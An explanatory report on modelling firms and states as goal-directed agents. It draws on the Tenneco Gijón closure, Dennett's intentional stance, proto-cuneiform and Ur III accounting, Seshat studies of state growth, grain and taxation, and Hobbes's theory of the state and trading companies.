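# Firms and States as Goal-Directed Information-Processing Systems

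## What it means to model a firm or state as an agent

Firms, government offices and states consist of many people, yet economists, lawyers and historians often describe each of them as one actor, saying for example that a company seeks profit or a state wants security. These bodies also gather records, process them and act on the results, so people have compared them to machines that do the same. Thomas Hobbes described the state as an artificial man in 1651, economists have argued since the 1930s over whether firms really maximise profit, and engineers now build small organisations whose workers are AI programs. In each case, someone has to judge whether it is better to describe the organisation as one agent with a goal or to describe its members.

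### One closure, three descriptions

On 5 September 2013, managers at a shock-absorber factory in Gijón, Spain, told the staff's elected works council that the factory would close and all 221 employees would lose their jobs. The owner, the American car-parts maker Tenneco, cited reduced profitability and weaker competitiveness. The plant had never reported an operating loss and had run at full capacity since early that year. *We say no to La Monroe closure!* (Köhler and González Begega, 2018) reconstructs the events from interviews, mostly with the workforce.

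One can describe the closure as the act of a single agent. Tenneco sought lower costs, and the consultants Ernst & Young had drawn up a plan, Project ICARUS, to move labour-intensive production to places with lower wages and to save a good deal of tax. Anyone who knew that goal, and knew the wages in Spain, Poland and Russia, would have expected the work to go east. The plant's record would not have puzzled them either, since a firm with this goal compares what a plant earns with what the same production would earn elsewhere. A spokesman for Federal Mogul, a Detroit manufacturer, reportedly gave this very reason for a move in the early 1970s: the company made money in Detroit but could make more in Alabama. (The remark comes from a congressman's speech, which the Heritage Foundation's *The Closing of Profitable Plants* quotes.)

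The closure also looks like the outcome of bargaining among Tenneco's members. A works council member told Köhler and González Begega that Gijón had no "godfather", meaning no manager in Tenneco's European headquarters who came from the plant and would speak up for it. Local managers had no real say, which matters because managers who live among their workers tend to protect them. *Trade-offs in Staying Close* points out that firing neighbours is embarrassing, and that embarrassment can conflict with the shareholders' interest. Kirkham, in *Downsizing and facility location*, surveyed managers who had chosen which of several similar plants to shut and found that they did not always go by financial information. Small size and distance from head office counted against a site. So bargaining may explain why Gijón closed when other Western European plants stayed open, which the goal of lower costs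 alone does not. But the council members also said that their plant had already paid back its investment while others had not, and a cost-minimising firm would care about that too.

A description by selection doesn't require a goal. If competition removes firms with high costs, the survivors will be firms that moved production, whatever their managers had in mind. Economists have long disputed how strongly competition works in this way. At Gijón, the evidence for selection is indirect. Köhler and González Begega mention routine comparisons between plants and constant pressure on headquarters to have something to show shareholders and potential buyers of the company. They favour the bargaining account and say that the consultants only supplied rational-sounding arguments for a political decision. Their material leans towards that view, because the interviews with corporate managers stayed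 confidential and the workers could see little of what happened at headquarters.

All three descriptions could be true together, but they lead to different expectations. Suppose wages in Poland doubled. The single-agent description predicts that production would leave Poland. Someone using the bargaining description would first ask who now sits in the European headquarters. The selection description predicts little about Tenneco in particular, only that firms that stayed in Poland would become rarer.

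### Agents, goals and information

In this report, an agent is a system whose behaviour one can predict well by ascribing to it a goal and information about its surroundings. Korinek and Balwit (2022) use a similar definition in *Aligned with Whom?*, calling an entity an agent whenever it is useful to describe it as pursuing goals. They define a goal as a summary of what the entity is trying to achieve. In their example, a driver who sees someone walk straight up to a crosswalk infers that the person means to cross, which is far quicker than working out where the leg movements will lead. They apply the same definition to a business that produces to earn profits and to a government that looks after the safety of its citizens.

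How useful it is to treat something as an agent is a matter of degree and depends on the situation. Korinek and Balwit note that one may want to treat a robot as an agent while it works and as a piece of metal when it is scrapped. Similarly, an investor may find it useful to treat Tenneco as one agent, but a union negotiator who has to find out which manager can be persuaded probably will not. The definition also does not specify what kind of thing a firm is. Gindis (2009) criticises economists both for calling the firm a legal fiction and for reducing it to the sum of its contracts or owners, but one can call a firm an agent without taking a side in that dispute.

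Information processing means collecting, storing, combining and passing on records or messages so that a decision can depend on them. Tenneco processed information when it compared its plants, but the comparisons left out facts that mattered. When the company's chief operating officer visited Gijón in July 2014, ten months after the closure announcement, he was surprised to find a seaside city with a large port, from which the plant could ship its products. Evidently no report had made this clear to him. To predict a firm's behaviour from its goal, an observer therefore needs to know which facts reach the people who decide, because the firm may not act on everything its employees know.

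### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the standard account of when it is legitimate to ascribe a goal. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) distinguishes three ways to predict what a thing will do. One can take the physical stance and work from the thing's material and the laws of physics. One can take the design stance, which ignores the material, and assume that the thing will do what its maker designed it to do. This is how people know when an alarm clock will ring without opening it. Or one can take the intentional stance and treat the thing as a rational agent. One works out what it ought to believe given its place in the world, then what it ought to want, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

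Observers can predict what an organisation will do from either the design stance or the intentional stance. From the design stance, they can use a clerk's rule book to predict that an office will stamp a form once it is submitted. When the rules don't cover a situation, they may turn to the intentional stance and ask what the office is trying to achieve.

For Dennett, ascribing beliefs and goals to something is justified when the resulting predictions come true. He takes this intentional stance toward people, chess computers, and even clams. He does not claim that it gives very precise predictions. We can't use it to predict exactly what a stock trader will buy, but we may be very confident that the trader will not buy utilities today. Similarly, Tenneco's goal of lowering costs suggested that it would move a plant east, but not which one.

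Dennett denies that the intentional stance makes goals a matter of taste. Anyone is free to adopt the stance or not, but whether it then succeeds is an objective fact. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues instead that goal-directedness cannot be an objective measure, because it only indicates how well a formal model fits the system, and the modeller chose the model. It also raises the problem of how specifically to describe a goal. A player could be trying to win the match or to win it by a certain margin. The closure is likewise consistent with several goals for Tenneco, such as lower wages, lower wages and taxes together, or a higher share price. The disagreement is narrower than it sounds, since both sides treat a goal as a matter of fit between a description and a system. A claim about a firm's or state's goal therefore has to state the goal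 precisely and name the rival description it is supposed to fit better than.

### The triviality problem

Another difficulty is that some goal can be found to fit the behaviour of any object. Dennett raised this objection to his own account, using the lectern in his lecture room as an example. He imagined that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to remain there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, as the lectern does. He answers that nobody learns anything from this, because everyone already knew the lectern would not move and he had chosen the belief and desire to fit.

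Economists and decision theorists face the same problem with utility functions. A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, and an agent maximises it by choosing the option with the highest number. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) observes that utility maximisation can trivially describe any behaviour if the function may be defined over histories of actions. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, from AI Impacts, gives the example of a creature that only twitches, which perfectly maximises a utility function that assigns the highest number to twitching.

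A firm with two options illustrates the problem. Each year it produces in either Spain or Poland, and which country is cheaper varies from year to year. If the firm's choice depends only on which is cheaper, it can follow one of just four rules.

| Rule | Constant function (0 for everything) | Function that gives 1 for obeying the rule | Lower production cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Spain | maximised | maximised | only when Spain is cheaper |
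| Always Poland | maximised | maximised | only when Poland is cheaper |
| The cheaper country | maximised | maximised | maximised |
| The dearer country | maximised | maximised | never |

The constant function scores every option equally, so whatever the firm does is optimal. The made-to-measure function also fits any rule, because the observer writes it after seeing the rule. The goal of lower production cost, by contrast, excludes three rules out of four, so an observer who names that goal before seeing the rule can be wrong.

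Identifying a firm's goal also takes more than one observation. If Poland is cheaper this year and the firm produces there, it may be following costs or it may always choose Poland. To tell which, we need to see where it produces in a year when Spain is cheaper. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) builds a formal measure using a similar example, in which a mouse can go left or right and the cheese may be on either side. The paper avoids the trivial result by scoring the goal on outcomes such as getting the cheese and excluding the mouse's own movements.

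### Four claims that run together

Writers who call a corporation or state an agent may be making any of four claims, and evidence for one often does not support the next.

The weakest claim is that an organization processes information. A land registry does this, yet we can understand it completely from its rules without ascribing any goal to it. The claim that an organization has a goal is stronger, because it requires that a goal fixed in advance predict what the organization does. A shop with a single owner may easily meet this test, but the goal is then the owner's.

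A still stronger claim is that no individual member could change the goal by deciding to. Tenneco's plan must have seemed beyond anyone's control to the people in Gijón, and European managers told the European Commission that relocation was unavoidable. Yet when the Commission's vice president took the matter up with Tenneco's president, headquarters amended the plan. The top of the firm could change a decision that no one at the plant could. The episode does not show whether the president could also have given up the pursuit of lower costs, with shareholders watching.

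The last claim is that the body has a mind, with experiences or beliefs in the full sense. *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) quotes Dennett's earlier remark that some computers are undeniably intentional systems, whether or not a computer can be conscious. Dennett went further in *True Believers*, holding that anything whose behavior the intentional stance predicts reliably and in rich detail is a believer in the fullest sense. One can accept his method of prediction without accepting that conclusion. Describing firms and states as goal-directed information processors involves only the first three claims, and the question of minds plays no part in what follows.

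### Prediction, persistence and correction

Three tests help decide whether to describe a firm or state as an agent. It passes the prediction test if its goal predicts its responses to change better than a model of its members does. It passes the persistence test if it keeps pursuing that goal after its members are replaced. It passes the correction test if it changes course when something blocks it but still pursues the same goal.

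The ideas of persistence and correction both draw on Dennett's essay. He imagines Martians who can calculate every movement of a stockbroker ordering 500 shares of General Motors. They would still miss something if they didn't see that another person could have placed the order with different movements and had the same effect on the market. In another of his examples, a woman learns by telephone that her husband will be home within the hour with a bottle of wine. A listener can predict the car's arrival without knowing the junctions on the way, because the driver will deal with them.

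No single test is enough to justify modeling something as an agent. Lightning does well on the test of correction. An electrician told Dennett that it always wants to find the best way to ground, but sometimes gets tricked into taking second-best paths. But physics predicts lightning at least as well, so attributing a goal to it adds no predictive power. Similarly, a policy can persist through a complete change of ministers because each new minister faces the same voters and the same budget. In that case, a model of the individual ministers also predicts that the policy will persist.

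Tenneco is a mixed case when judged by the goal set down in Project ICARUS before the conflict began. From November 2013, Spanish courts ruled against the closure and stopped the company from removing the machinery. By March 2014 they had forced it to take the workers back with full pay for the lost months. That month the Crimea crisis broke out and Tenneco gave up its planned factory in Russia. It reopened the Gijón plant in July with 117 employees for a transitional period, and sold it to a German investment fund in March 2016.

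- On prediction, a firm that minimises costs would reconsider once closure became expensive. But an EU officer who followed the talks thought that Tenneco's president felt misinformed by his European managers, and a model of the members would predict a reversal from that. The officer and a historian whom Köhler and González Begega interviewed also disagreed about whether Crimea mattered.
- On persistence, Tenneco replaced the plant's director in March 2013 and brought in a new management team in August 2014, and it still left Gijón in the end. This is weak evidence, because the turnover took place at the plant and the decisions came from elsewhere.
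- On correction, the sale looks like a second route to the old end if the end was to be rid of Gijón. If it was to make shock absorbers more cheaply, as ICARUS had it, a sale forced by a failed closure is at best a partial success. To choose the first reading because it fits would be the lectern over again.

One closure cannot settle the question. A fair test would need many decisions, including some where costs changed under the same managers and some where new managers faced the same costs.

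### The delegation problem

The officer's remark about the misinformed president illustrates the delegation problem, which arises in every organisation larger than one person. The problem is how to get someone who acts for you, and who knows things you do not, to serve your ends. Economists call it the principal-agent problem, in which the principal delegates a task and the agent carries it out. This is a second, narrower use of "agent", as Korinek and Balwit warn. A plant manager is an agent in this sense simply because he works for someone else.

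Adam Smith described the problem in *The Wealth of Nations*, in a passage that Jensen and Meckling's *Theory of the Firm* (1979 printing) quotes at its opening. He wrote that the directors of a joint-stock company manage other people's money, and one cannot expect them to watch over it as anxiously as partners watch over their own. Closer supervision helps only up to a point. Korinek and Balwit stress that a principal gains from delegating because the other person has more time, skill or knowledge, which are useless without some freedom to use them. That freedom also lets the other person pursue different ends.

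Delegation therefore affects whether a firm behaves like one agent. If every employee served the owners perfectly, we could predict the firm's behaviour from the owners' goal and what its people knew. Because they do not, economists need to explain why a firm full of people with conflicting aims would ever appear to maximise profit. Jensen and Meckling (1976) complained that economists had taken only a few tentative steps towards such an explanation, and that their "theory of the firm" treated the firm as a black box that somehow maximised profit.

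## Record-keeping and the growth of early states, 3300 BCE to 1500 CE

The delegation problem is far older than the firm. By the late fourth millennium BCE, the city of Uruk in southern Mesopotamia covered about 200 hectares and had perhaps 40,000 or more inhabitants. Nobody controlling grain, animals and workers on that scale could oversee them all in person. The earliest known writing comes from the accounts that Uruk's administrators kept, and almost all the oldest tablets are administrative.

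### From clay counters to tablets

Writing grew out of counting devices. Shortly before 3300 BCE, administrators began to enclose small clay counters in hollow clay balls and roll a seal over the surface, which protected the count. They sometimes pressed marks matching the counters into the outside. They then made flat tablets with similar marks, and later added drawn signs for the goods. Scholars call the resulting script proto-cuneiform.

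Damerow (2012) explains in *The Origins of Writing and Arithmetic* that to control a transfer of goods, an official needed to know the product, the amount, the person concerned and the office responsible. The first tablets gave only an amount and a seal, so a reader had to know the rest already. Proto-cuneiform scribes wrote down all four. In a sample of 86 related tablets, Damerow counts fewer than 30 signs and sign combinations for products but more than 300 for the people or offices involved. The scribes evidently put much effort into recording who was answerable for what, although some imbalance is to be expected because a storehouse holds few kinds of goods and deals with many people.

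### A proto-cuneiform account, line by line

One tablet from Uruk lists eight labourers. Englund's *Accounting in Proto-Cuneiform* describes how the scribe separated five females from three males and then sorted each group by age, down to the infants. Scribes used the same format for livestock, and the same special numeral for young humans and young animals. About fifty such accounts survive, and they include what appear to be personal names. Englund thinks the 27 people named in a related set from Jemdet Nasr were probably slaves whom Babylonians had seized from their neighbours.

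The grain accounts involve more calculation. The clearest is a school exercise, possibly from the city of Larsa, in which a trainee worked out how much barley a batch of food and beer required. Each entry gives a number of items and the grain needed to make them. The unit of grain was probably one labourer's ration for a month, or about 25 litres.

| Item | Number | Grain for each | Grain for all |
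|---|---|---|---|
| Dry product, 1st kind | 60 | 1/5 | 12 |
| Dry product, 2nd kind | 120 | 1/10 | 12 |
| Dry product, 3rd kind | 120 | 1/15 | 8 |
| Dry product, 4th kind | 300 | 1/20 | 15 |
| Dry product, 5th kind | 600 | 1/25 | 24 |
| Small ration | 6,000 | 1/30 | 200 |
| Beer, 1st kind | 120 | about 1/4 | 31.2 |
| Beer, 2nd kind | 180 | 1/5 | 36 |
| Beer, 3rd kind | 300 | 1/15 | 20 |

The trainee put the totals on the back of the tablet. The 1,200 dry products in the first five rows needed 71 units of ground barley, the small rations 200 and the 600 jars of beer 87.2, for a total of 358.2 units, or roughly 9,000 litres. The trainee calculated the malt for the beer at about three-fifths of the beer's grain and entered it separately as 52.2 units. The small rations matched the administrators' calendar, which had replaced the natural one with a year of twelve thirty-day months. Each was one-thirtieth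 of a monthly ration, or a day's food, so 6,000 of them would feed 200 labourers for a month.

A real account from Jemdet Nasr has the same layout as the exercise but adds signs for the people involved, the type of transaction (rations), the place or office it came from and the period it covered. The scribe also listed animals, butter oil, textiles, fish and dried fruit below a double line, but the grand total includes only the goods with a value in grain.

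With such a total, whoever ran the storehouse could decide how much barley to release and later check whether the bakers and brewers had delivered enough for the barley they drew. This use is an inference, because the tablets record quantities, not decisions. Englund also warns that we can't tell whether the grain figures describe the barley actually used or a value that officials assigned to the products. Either way, the conversion put bread and beer on one scale, so someone who had never seen the bakery could compare them.

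### A foreman's debt

By the Third Dynasty of Ur ("Ur III", roughly 2100 to 2000 BCE), about a thousand years later, scribes had extended this method from bread and beer to work. Englund notes that they could express values in silver, grain or fish, and finally in labour time, and set far more elaborate production norms than the early scribes did.

Once work had a unit, a scribe could keep a running account for a foreman. The scribe charged the foreman with the days his crew owed and credited him with the work they delivered, converted into days at the official norm. The scribe then carried any shortfall into the next account as a debt. In an invented example, a foreman has 20 workers for a 30-day month and so owes 600 workdays. If the norm is 10 litres of flour per workday and the crew delivers 5,400 litres, the scribe credits him with 540 days. The missing 60 days are added to the next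 month's 600, so the foreman owes 660 days, although his crew can work only 600.

Measuring output and recording labor debts on tablets was a way of dealing with the delegation problem. The foreman knew how hard his crew had worked and the officials above him did not, but they could measure the flour the crew produced. A new official could also read the debt off the last tablet and demand the same number of days of work, without relying on anyone's memory.

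### Knotted cords

The Inca governed the largest state in the Americas from Cuzco, in the Andes, and had no script in the usual sense. Their officials kept accounts on khipus, which were knotted cords hung from a main cord. The type and position of a knot gave a digit and its decimal place, and a keeper could record a count on one cord and a total on another. Specialists used khipus to track people, goods and labour owed to the state.

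*Social Scale and Collective Computation* (Kohler, Bird and Wolpert 2022) defines writing systems broadly enough to include the khipu as well as clay tablets, since both store information on a lasting medium. This definition seems right for administrative purposes. Uruk's scribes needed tablets to link a reliable number to a product and a person, and scholars have had little success in finding the sounds of any spoken language in their signs.

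### Scale and information in the Seshat data

Whether record-keeping mattered for the growth of states in general can't be answered from a few accounts, so researchers have turned to Seshat, a databank whose staff and advisers code the features of past societies century by century. Shin, Price and colleagues (2020), in *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution*, used 414 data points on 285 polities (politically independent societies, from villages to empires) in 30 regions of the world. Earlier researchers had combined 51 Seshat variables into nine measures of complexity. Four describe scale (population, territory, the population of the capital and the number of levels in the hierarchy), and the other five describe government, infrastructure, writing, texts and money.

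Shin and colleagues then used principal component analysis. The first component is the weighted sum of the measures that varies most across the data, and the second is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first. In the Seshat data, the first component accounts for 77.2% of the variance. All nine measures count positively towards it, with loadings (roughly, correlations with the component) between 0.80 and 0.93, so a polity that scores high on one measure usually scores high on the others.

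The second component accounts for only 6.0% of the variance. Writing (0.31), money (0.28) and texts (0.24) raise a polity's score on it, as do infrastructure (0.12) and government (0.09) to a smaller degree. Territory (−0.35), capital population (−0.27), total population (−0.25) and levels of hierarchy (−0.15) lower the score. A polity therefore scores high when its records and money are advanced for its size.

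The second component accounts for only 6% of the variance, but Shin and colleagues use a sine wave to show why it might matter. For points along the wave, the first component accounts for 98% of the variance but does not capture the wave at all. They looked for a similar curve in the history of states by averaging the second-component scores of polities with similar first-component scores. The average fell as first-component scores rose to about −2.5, rose between there and about −0.5, and then fell again.

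They interpret the curve as three phases of growth. Polities first grow mainly in size. At the first turning point, the Scale Threshold, polities begin to improve their records and money faster than they grow. At the second, the Information Threshold, they have enough capacity to expand again. Upper Egypt around 3600 BCE and Iceland around 1000 CE were both near the Scale Threshold. Japan's Kansai region passed the Information Threshold between 400 and 500 CE, and by 600 CE it was adopting Chinese-style script and fiscal policies. According to Kohler and colleagues, the median polity had about 23,000 people near the Scale Threshold and 87,000 near the Information Threshold, while the means were 48,000 and 300,000.

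One plausible reason for such a sequence is that small polities gain little from writing, while large ones may be unable to grow further without it. Writing takes many resources, because a society has to support scribes and eventually schools and archives. But the analysis doesn't establish that this is what happened.

Shin and colleagues warn that polities may appear to grow more alike in the last phase simply because the measures are saturated. Seshat's coders chose features with pre-modern societies in mind, and a polity that already has the maximum score for writing can't score any higher, however much its archives improve. The same ceiling could account for part of the final downturn, since population can keep rising after the writing score has stopped. The main results also come from inspecting the plots by eye. Kohler and colleagues, two of whom worked on the original study, describe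 the model as tentative and as a "framing device". They note that averaging along the second component instead of the first would give a different figure, and that nobody had yet checked whether polities without good records grow more slowly as they approach the Scale Threshold.

Cuzco is the hardest case to explain. It is the only one of the six American regions sampled to cross the Information Threshold, reaching 0.02 on the first component in 1500 CE, yet it scores a very low −2.26 on the second. Taken at face value, these scores mean that the Inca built a very large state with poor information processing, which the thresholds suggest should not happen. Kohler and colleagues report that the archaeologist Steven Wernke objects to the coding because Seshat's categories for writing assume that signs represent the sounds of speech, which the khipu's knots probably did not. If he is right,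 the low score reflects how little the khipu resembled a script and is weak evidence of how well the Inca kept accounts.

### Warfare as a rival explanation

The thresholds describe the average order of events, and records could come before growth without causing it. Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues came closer to a causal test in *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity* (2022). They used a later release of Seshat with 373 societies in 35 regions and asked which features of a society in one century predict its scale, hierarchy and government in the next. They tried more than 100,000 combinations of 17 possible causes and penalised models that needed more terms to fit the data.

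Warfare and agriculture came out ahead. The best model for scale was

Scale(t+1) = −0.24 + 1.2 Scale(t) − 0.04 Scale(t)² + 0.10 Agri(t) + 0.00002 AgriLag(t) + 0.16 IronCav(t) + error

where t counts centuries, Agri is the yield of the land, AgriLag the number of years since people adopted farming, and IronCav the spread of iron weapons and cavalry. Scale is logarithmic, so one unit means a tenfold increase. When iron and cavalry both reach a region, IronCav goes from 0 to 2 and adds 0.32 to the next century's scale, which is roughly a doubling.

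States could have caused the military advances rather than the other way round. Turchin and colleagues reply that stateless people on the steppe north of the Black Sea invented mounted warfare, which then spread to states that had to work hard to get horses.

Information systems appeared in the best models for two of the three outcomes, with a positive effect each time, but neither effect was statistically significant. This result counts against the idea that better records drive states to grow. It is weaker evidence against the idea that poor records hold states back, because they would constrain only polities that had reached the limit of their records, and a regression that pools villages with empires could easily miss that effect.

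These studies are also not fully independent of one another. The scoping review *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)* found eight quantitative studies of social complexity, six of which use Seshat data. *The two types of society* sorted polities with a different statistical method and largely replicated earlier findings, but it used the same 51 variables. If Seshat's coders have misjudged the khipu, all of these analyses that include Cuzco contain the same error.

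### Grain, taxes and writing

The political scientist James Scott argued in *Against the Grain* (2017) that early states depended on cereals because cereals are easy to tax. A passage quoted in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019) points out that farmers in the Middle East had also domesticated lentils, chickpeas and peas, and that China had taro and soybean, yet no "lentil states" arose. Cereals grow above ground in fixed fields, ripen at a predictable time and keep well, so a tax collector knows when to come and what he should find. Root crops are harder to tax because a farmer can leave them in the ground until the collector has gone. The same concern underlies Scott's wider concept of legibility, the simplification of people and land for officials at a distance.

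*The Origin of the State* (Mayshar, Moav and colleagues, 2019) proposes an economic theory in which the elite creates the farming surplus, reversing the usual account that the surplus came first and fed the elite. Even a society that grows barely enough grain can have rulers, because an elite can seize some of the store. The farming population then shrinks until the remaining farmers produce more than they eat. A society that grows plenty of cassava may still have no rulers, because cassava rots too soon after harvest to be carried to a distant court. In the paper's formal model, farmers choose between cereals, which both bandits and the state can take, and tubers, which neither can. A state survives only if its taxes cover the cost of keeping bandits away, which requires cereals to be sufficiently more productive than tubers.

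This theory is hard to test because rulers may force people to grow grain, in which case the state explains the crop. Mayshar and colleagues therefore took data on more than 1,200 pre-industrial societies and replaced each society's actual main crop with the one predicted from the suitability of its land. Societies that grew cereals because the land favored them had more complex hierarchies, while the land's general productivity made no difference. The researchers also tested the theory on the exchange of crops between the Americas and the Old World after 1492. Hierarchy increased where the new crops widened the advantage of cereals over roots, and general productivity again had no such effect. They concede that none of their tests is conclusive and that taxation may not be the mechanism. Grain also needs storehouses and is easy to trade, and storage and trade might both call for leaders.

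The Seshat analysis did not support their finding. Turchin and colleagues included cereals among their 17 possible causes, but cereals appeared in only one of the best models, where their effect was negative and statistically insignificant. The two results may be compatible, since grain could help a first state form without helping it expand in later centuries, but neither study tested this.

To study the order of events, Opie and Atkinson (2025), in *State formation across cultures and the role of grain*, placed 868 cultures on a family tree of the world's languages. They counted a society as a state if it had at least three levels of authority above the local community. Cultures with related languages often inherit the same customs, so ten related grain-growing states are not ten separate pieces of evidence. The tree let them account for this shared ancestry and use a statistical model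 to estimate how readily societies gained or lost one trait depending on whether they already had another.

| Change | Condition | Rate without it | Rate with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Becoming a state | Intensive agriculture | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Adopting intensive agriculture | State | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| Becoming a state | Grain as main crop | 0 | 0.07 |
| Levying taxes | Grain as main crop | 0 | 0.09 |
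| Adopting writing | Taxation | 0 | 0.06 |
| Becoming a state | Writing | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| Adopting writing | State | 0.01 | 0.15 |

Judging by the estimated rates, intensive agriculture, with irrigation or fertiliser, looks more like a result of states than a cause. Grain comes before both states and taxes, and taxes come before writing. Writing and states each make the other more likely, and the estimated rate at which states lose writing is zero. But states could exist without writing, as did 6 of the 27 for which Opie and Atkinson had the relevant data. They counted only true writing, so a state that kept its accounts on knotted cords would appear to have none.

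Scott's argument depends on the link between grain and taxation, which has the weakest support of the links in this account. Opie and Atkinson used log Bayes factors to measure the evidence that two traits evolved together, with values above 10 counting as very strong and values below 2 as weak. The value was 48.40 for writing and statehood, 22.59 for grain and statehood, and 19.90 for taxation and writing. For grain and taxation it was only 3.38, and it fell to 1.41 when they allowed for the possibility that some language families already had grain at their root. They had information on taxes for just 83 societies.

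However, fourteen of the states, most of them in tropical Africa, did not have grain as their main crop. If the rate of becoming a state without grain is really zero, all fourteen must descend from grain-growing states that later changed crops, which is hard to believe. Opie and Atkinson looked separately at the 241 societies of the Atlantic–Congo language family, to which most of the exceptions belong, and found no evidence there that grain and statehood evolved together. They acknowledge that their model doesn't explicitly represent borrowing between neighbours, although the results mostly held when they assumed that the traits had spread recently. The societies in their sample were mainly described in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, so the sequence is a reconstruction from much later evidence.

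### Whose goal did the records serve?

Records let rulers tax people they had never met and hold foremen to set standards. It is less clear that records gave the state a goal of its own, and most of these theories do not require one. In Mayshar and colleagues' model, the state is simply an elite that maximises its net revenue. Opie and Atkinson write in *The real reason states first emerged thousands of years ago* that very small elites controlled early states and used writing to maintain extreme hierarchies.

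Opie and Atkinson estimate that states gave up crops other than grain at about nine times the rate of other societies (0.37 against 0.04). A state that seeks revenue would discourage crops it can't tax, but so would a king who seeks revenue. On the test of prediction, the data therefore give no reason to attribute the goal to the state rather than the king.

Before writing, an official's knowledge of who owed what could die with him. Written tablets let his successor carry on, which made it easier for an administration to keep pursuing an end while its staff changed. This persistence is weak evidence that a state had goals of its own, because a new king usually wanted barley for the same reasons as the old one. A model of the kings alone would predict the same continuity.

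The Ur III labour account comes closest to passing the test of correction. Each month it recorded the difference between the work a crew had done and the work it owed, and that difference was added to the next demand without anyone having to make a new decision. Still, the foreman had to do the correcting, and someone above him had set the norm. A ruler could have changed the goal of the whole procedure by lowering that norm.

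The thresholds in the Seshat data may not reflect any goal on the part of the polities or their leaders. Kohler and colleagues suggest that the thresholds could have arisen because competition eliminated polities whose records had not kept up with their size, or because human minds can handle only so much information. The first explanation, selection, could also apply to Tenneco's plants.

To show that an early state had a goal its rulers did not share, historians would need a case in which a ruler tried to change what the administration was doing and it carried on regardless. Accounts alone are unlikely to reveal such a case, because scribes recorded barley, beer and workers but not what the ruler wanted.

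## Hobbes's artificial person and the trading companies, 1600 to 1800

Thomas Hobbes published *Leviathan* in 1651, after a civil war over who had the right to act for England. In it he explained how a state made up of many people could count as one person. He also had a theory of trading companies. By then English and Dutch merchants had already formed companies that owned ships and warehouses on the other side of the world and outlived their founders.

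### The state as an artificial man

Hobbes opens *Leviathan* with automata, machines such as watches that move by springs and wheels. He argues that if a watch has a kind of artificial life, then people can also make an artificial man, and the state is one. Sovereignty is its soul and officials are its joints. Reward and punishment are the nerves that move each joint, counsellors supply the state's memory, and the laws are its reason and will. As Bhorat notes in a conference paper, the book mentions automata only this once. The argument for treating the state as one person comes later and doesn't depend on the comparison with machines.

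That argument is about representation. In *Of Persons, Authors, and Things Personated*, the book's sixteenth chapter, Hobbes traces the word "person" to the Latin for a stage mask. He calls someone who speaks or acts for another an actor, and whoever owns the actor's words and deeds the author. If a merchant authorises an attorney to sell his house, the sale binds the merchant as though he had made it himself. If the attorney also sells the merchant's ship by falsely claiming authority to do so, that contract binds only the attorney. An overseer can be the actor for a bridge, but because a bridge can't authorise anyone, the overseer's authority has to come from the people who own or govern it.

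If a thousand people each authorise the same man to act for them, they are still a thousand authors with a thousand opinions, but they have one actor. For Hobbes, a crowd can be one person only in this sense. The actor may also be an assembly, in which case the majority speaks for everyone because, Hobbes argues, opposing votes cancel out. If nine members vote five to four against a war, the four ayes cancel four of the noes, leaving one no unopposed. An assembly with an even number of members may tie and be unable to act.

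The next chapter, *Of the Causes, Generation, and Definition of a Commonwealth*, explains why people would agree to this. Hobbes argues that bees and ants live together without a government because what is good for each of them is also good for the rest. People compete for honour, and many think they could run public affairs better than those in charge, so their agreements fail unless someone can punish those who break them. Everyone therefore covenants with everyone else to give up the right of governing himself to one man or assembly, on condition that the others do the same. Hobbes says the result is more than agreement and calls it "a real unity of them all".

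### Whose will is it?

In Hobbes's account of a real unity, each subject promises to treat the sovereign's decisions as his own. After the promise there are as many wills as before, and one of them now binds the others, so the argument does not show that the state has a will of its own. Hobbes draws this consequence himself in *Of Civil Laws*. He writes that the commonwealth "is no person" and can act only through its representative, so the sovereign is the sole legislator. In *Of the Kingdome of God by Nature* he adds that a commonwealth without sovereign power is only a word.

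Hobbes's theory is mainly about responsibility. He argues in *Of Common-Wealth* that a subject can't accuse the sovereign of injuring him, because the subject is the author of everything the sovereign does and would be accusing himself. A subject who hates a war is as much its author as one who wanted it. Knowing that subjects are authors in Hobbes's sense therefore doesn't help an observer work out what they want or predict what the state will do next.

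The test of prediction gives no reason to look beyond the monarch in a Hobbesian monarchy, because the state changes course when he changes his mind. Hobbes also admits that a ruler has private interests and will usually put them first when they conflict with the public's, which is the delegation problem at the top of the state. A sovereign assembly is a harder case because no single member's wishes predict its decisions, although a list of all the members' opinions still would, at least for a single vote.

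The historian Quentin Skinner's *Hobbes and the purely artificial person of the state* (2012) starts from Hobbes's remark that he speaks of the "Seat of Power" and not of the men, and from his statement that the state occupies this seat. In a 2015 lecture, *Thomas Hobbes and the person of the state*, Skinner treats Hobbes as the leading contributor to the view that "the state" names a distinct person, whereas English speakers now tend to use the word to mean the government. If Skinner is right, the state can outlive any king, and a debt that one king contracts in its name can bind the next. His reading gives the state a continuous identity but leaves open whether it has continuous aims, since two successive kings may honour the same debt and want opposite things in every other respect. Commentators still dispute whether Hobbes considered this person a fiction, and one of them, David Runciman,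 has since extended the idea to artificial intelligence.

### Merchants as one body

Hobbes applied the same theory to companies. In *Of Systems Subject, Political, and Private* he treats a corporation as a subordinate body whose powers the sovereign sets out in a public letter. If a single representative exceeds the letter or the law, the act is his own, not the body's. Hobbes thought merchants incorporate to become the only buyers and the only sellers, both at home and abroad, and that this double monopoly hurts both the English and foreigners. Because he saw no common benefit to the company as a body, only the gain of each investor, he concluded that every investor should be free to attend its deliberations and see its accounts.

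The English East India Company had started much as he described. A royal charter of 1600 gave it a monopoly of English trade beyond the Cape of Good Hope, and until 1612 it ran separate voyages. *The “Separate Voyages” of the Company* reports that the original capital was too small for even one voyage. The Company demanded another four shillings in the pound, or 20%, from its subscribers, and some paid only after the Privy Council threatened them with prison.

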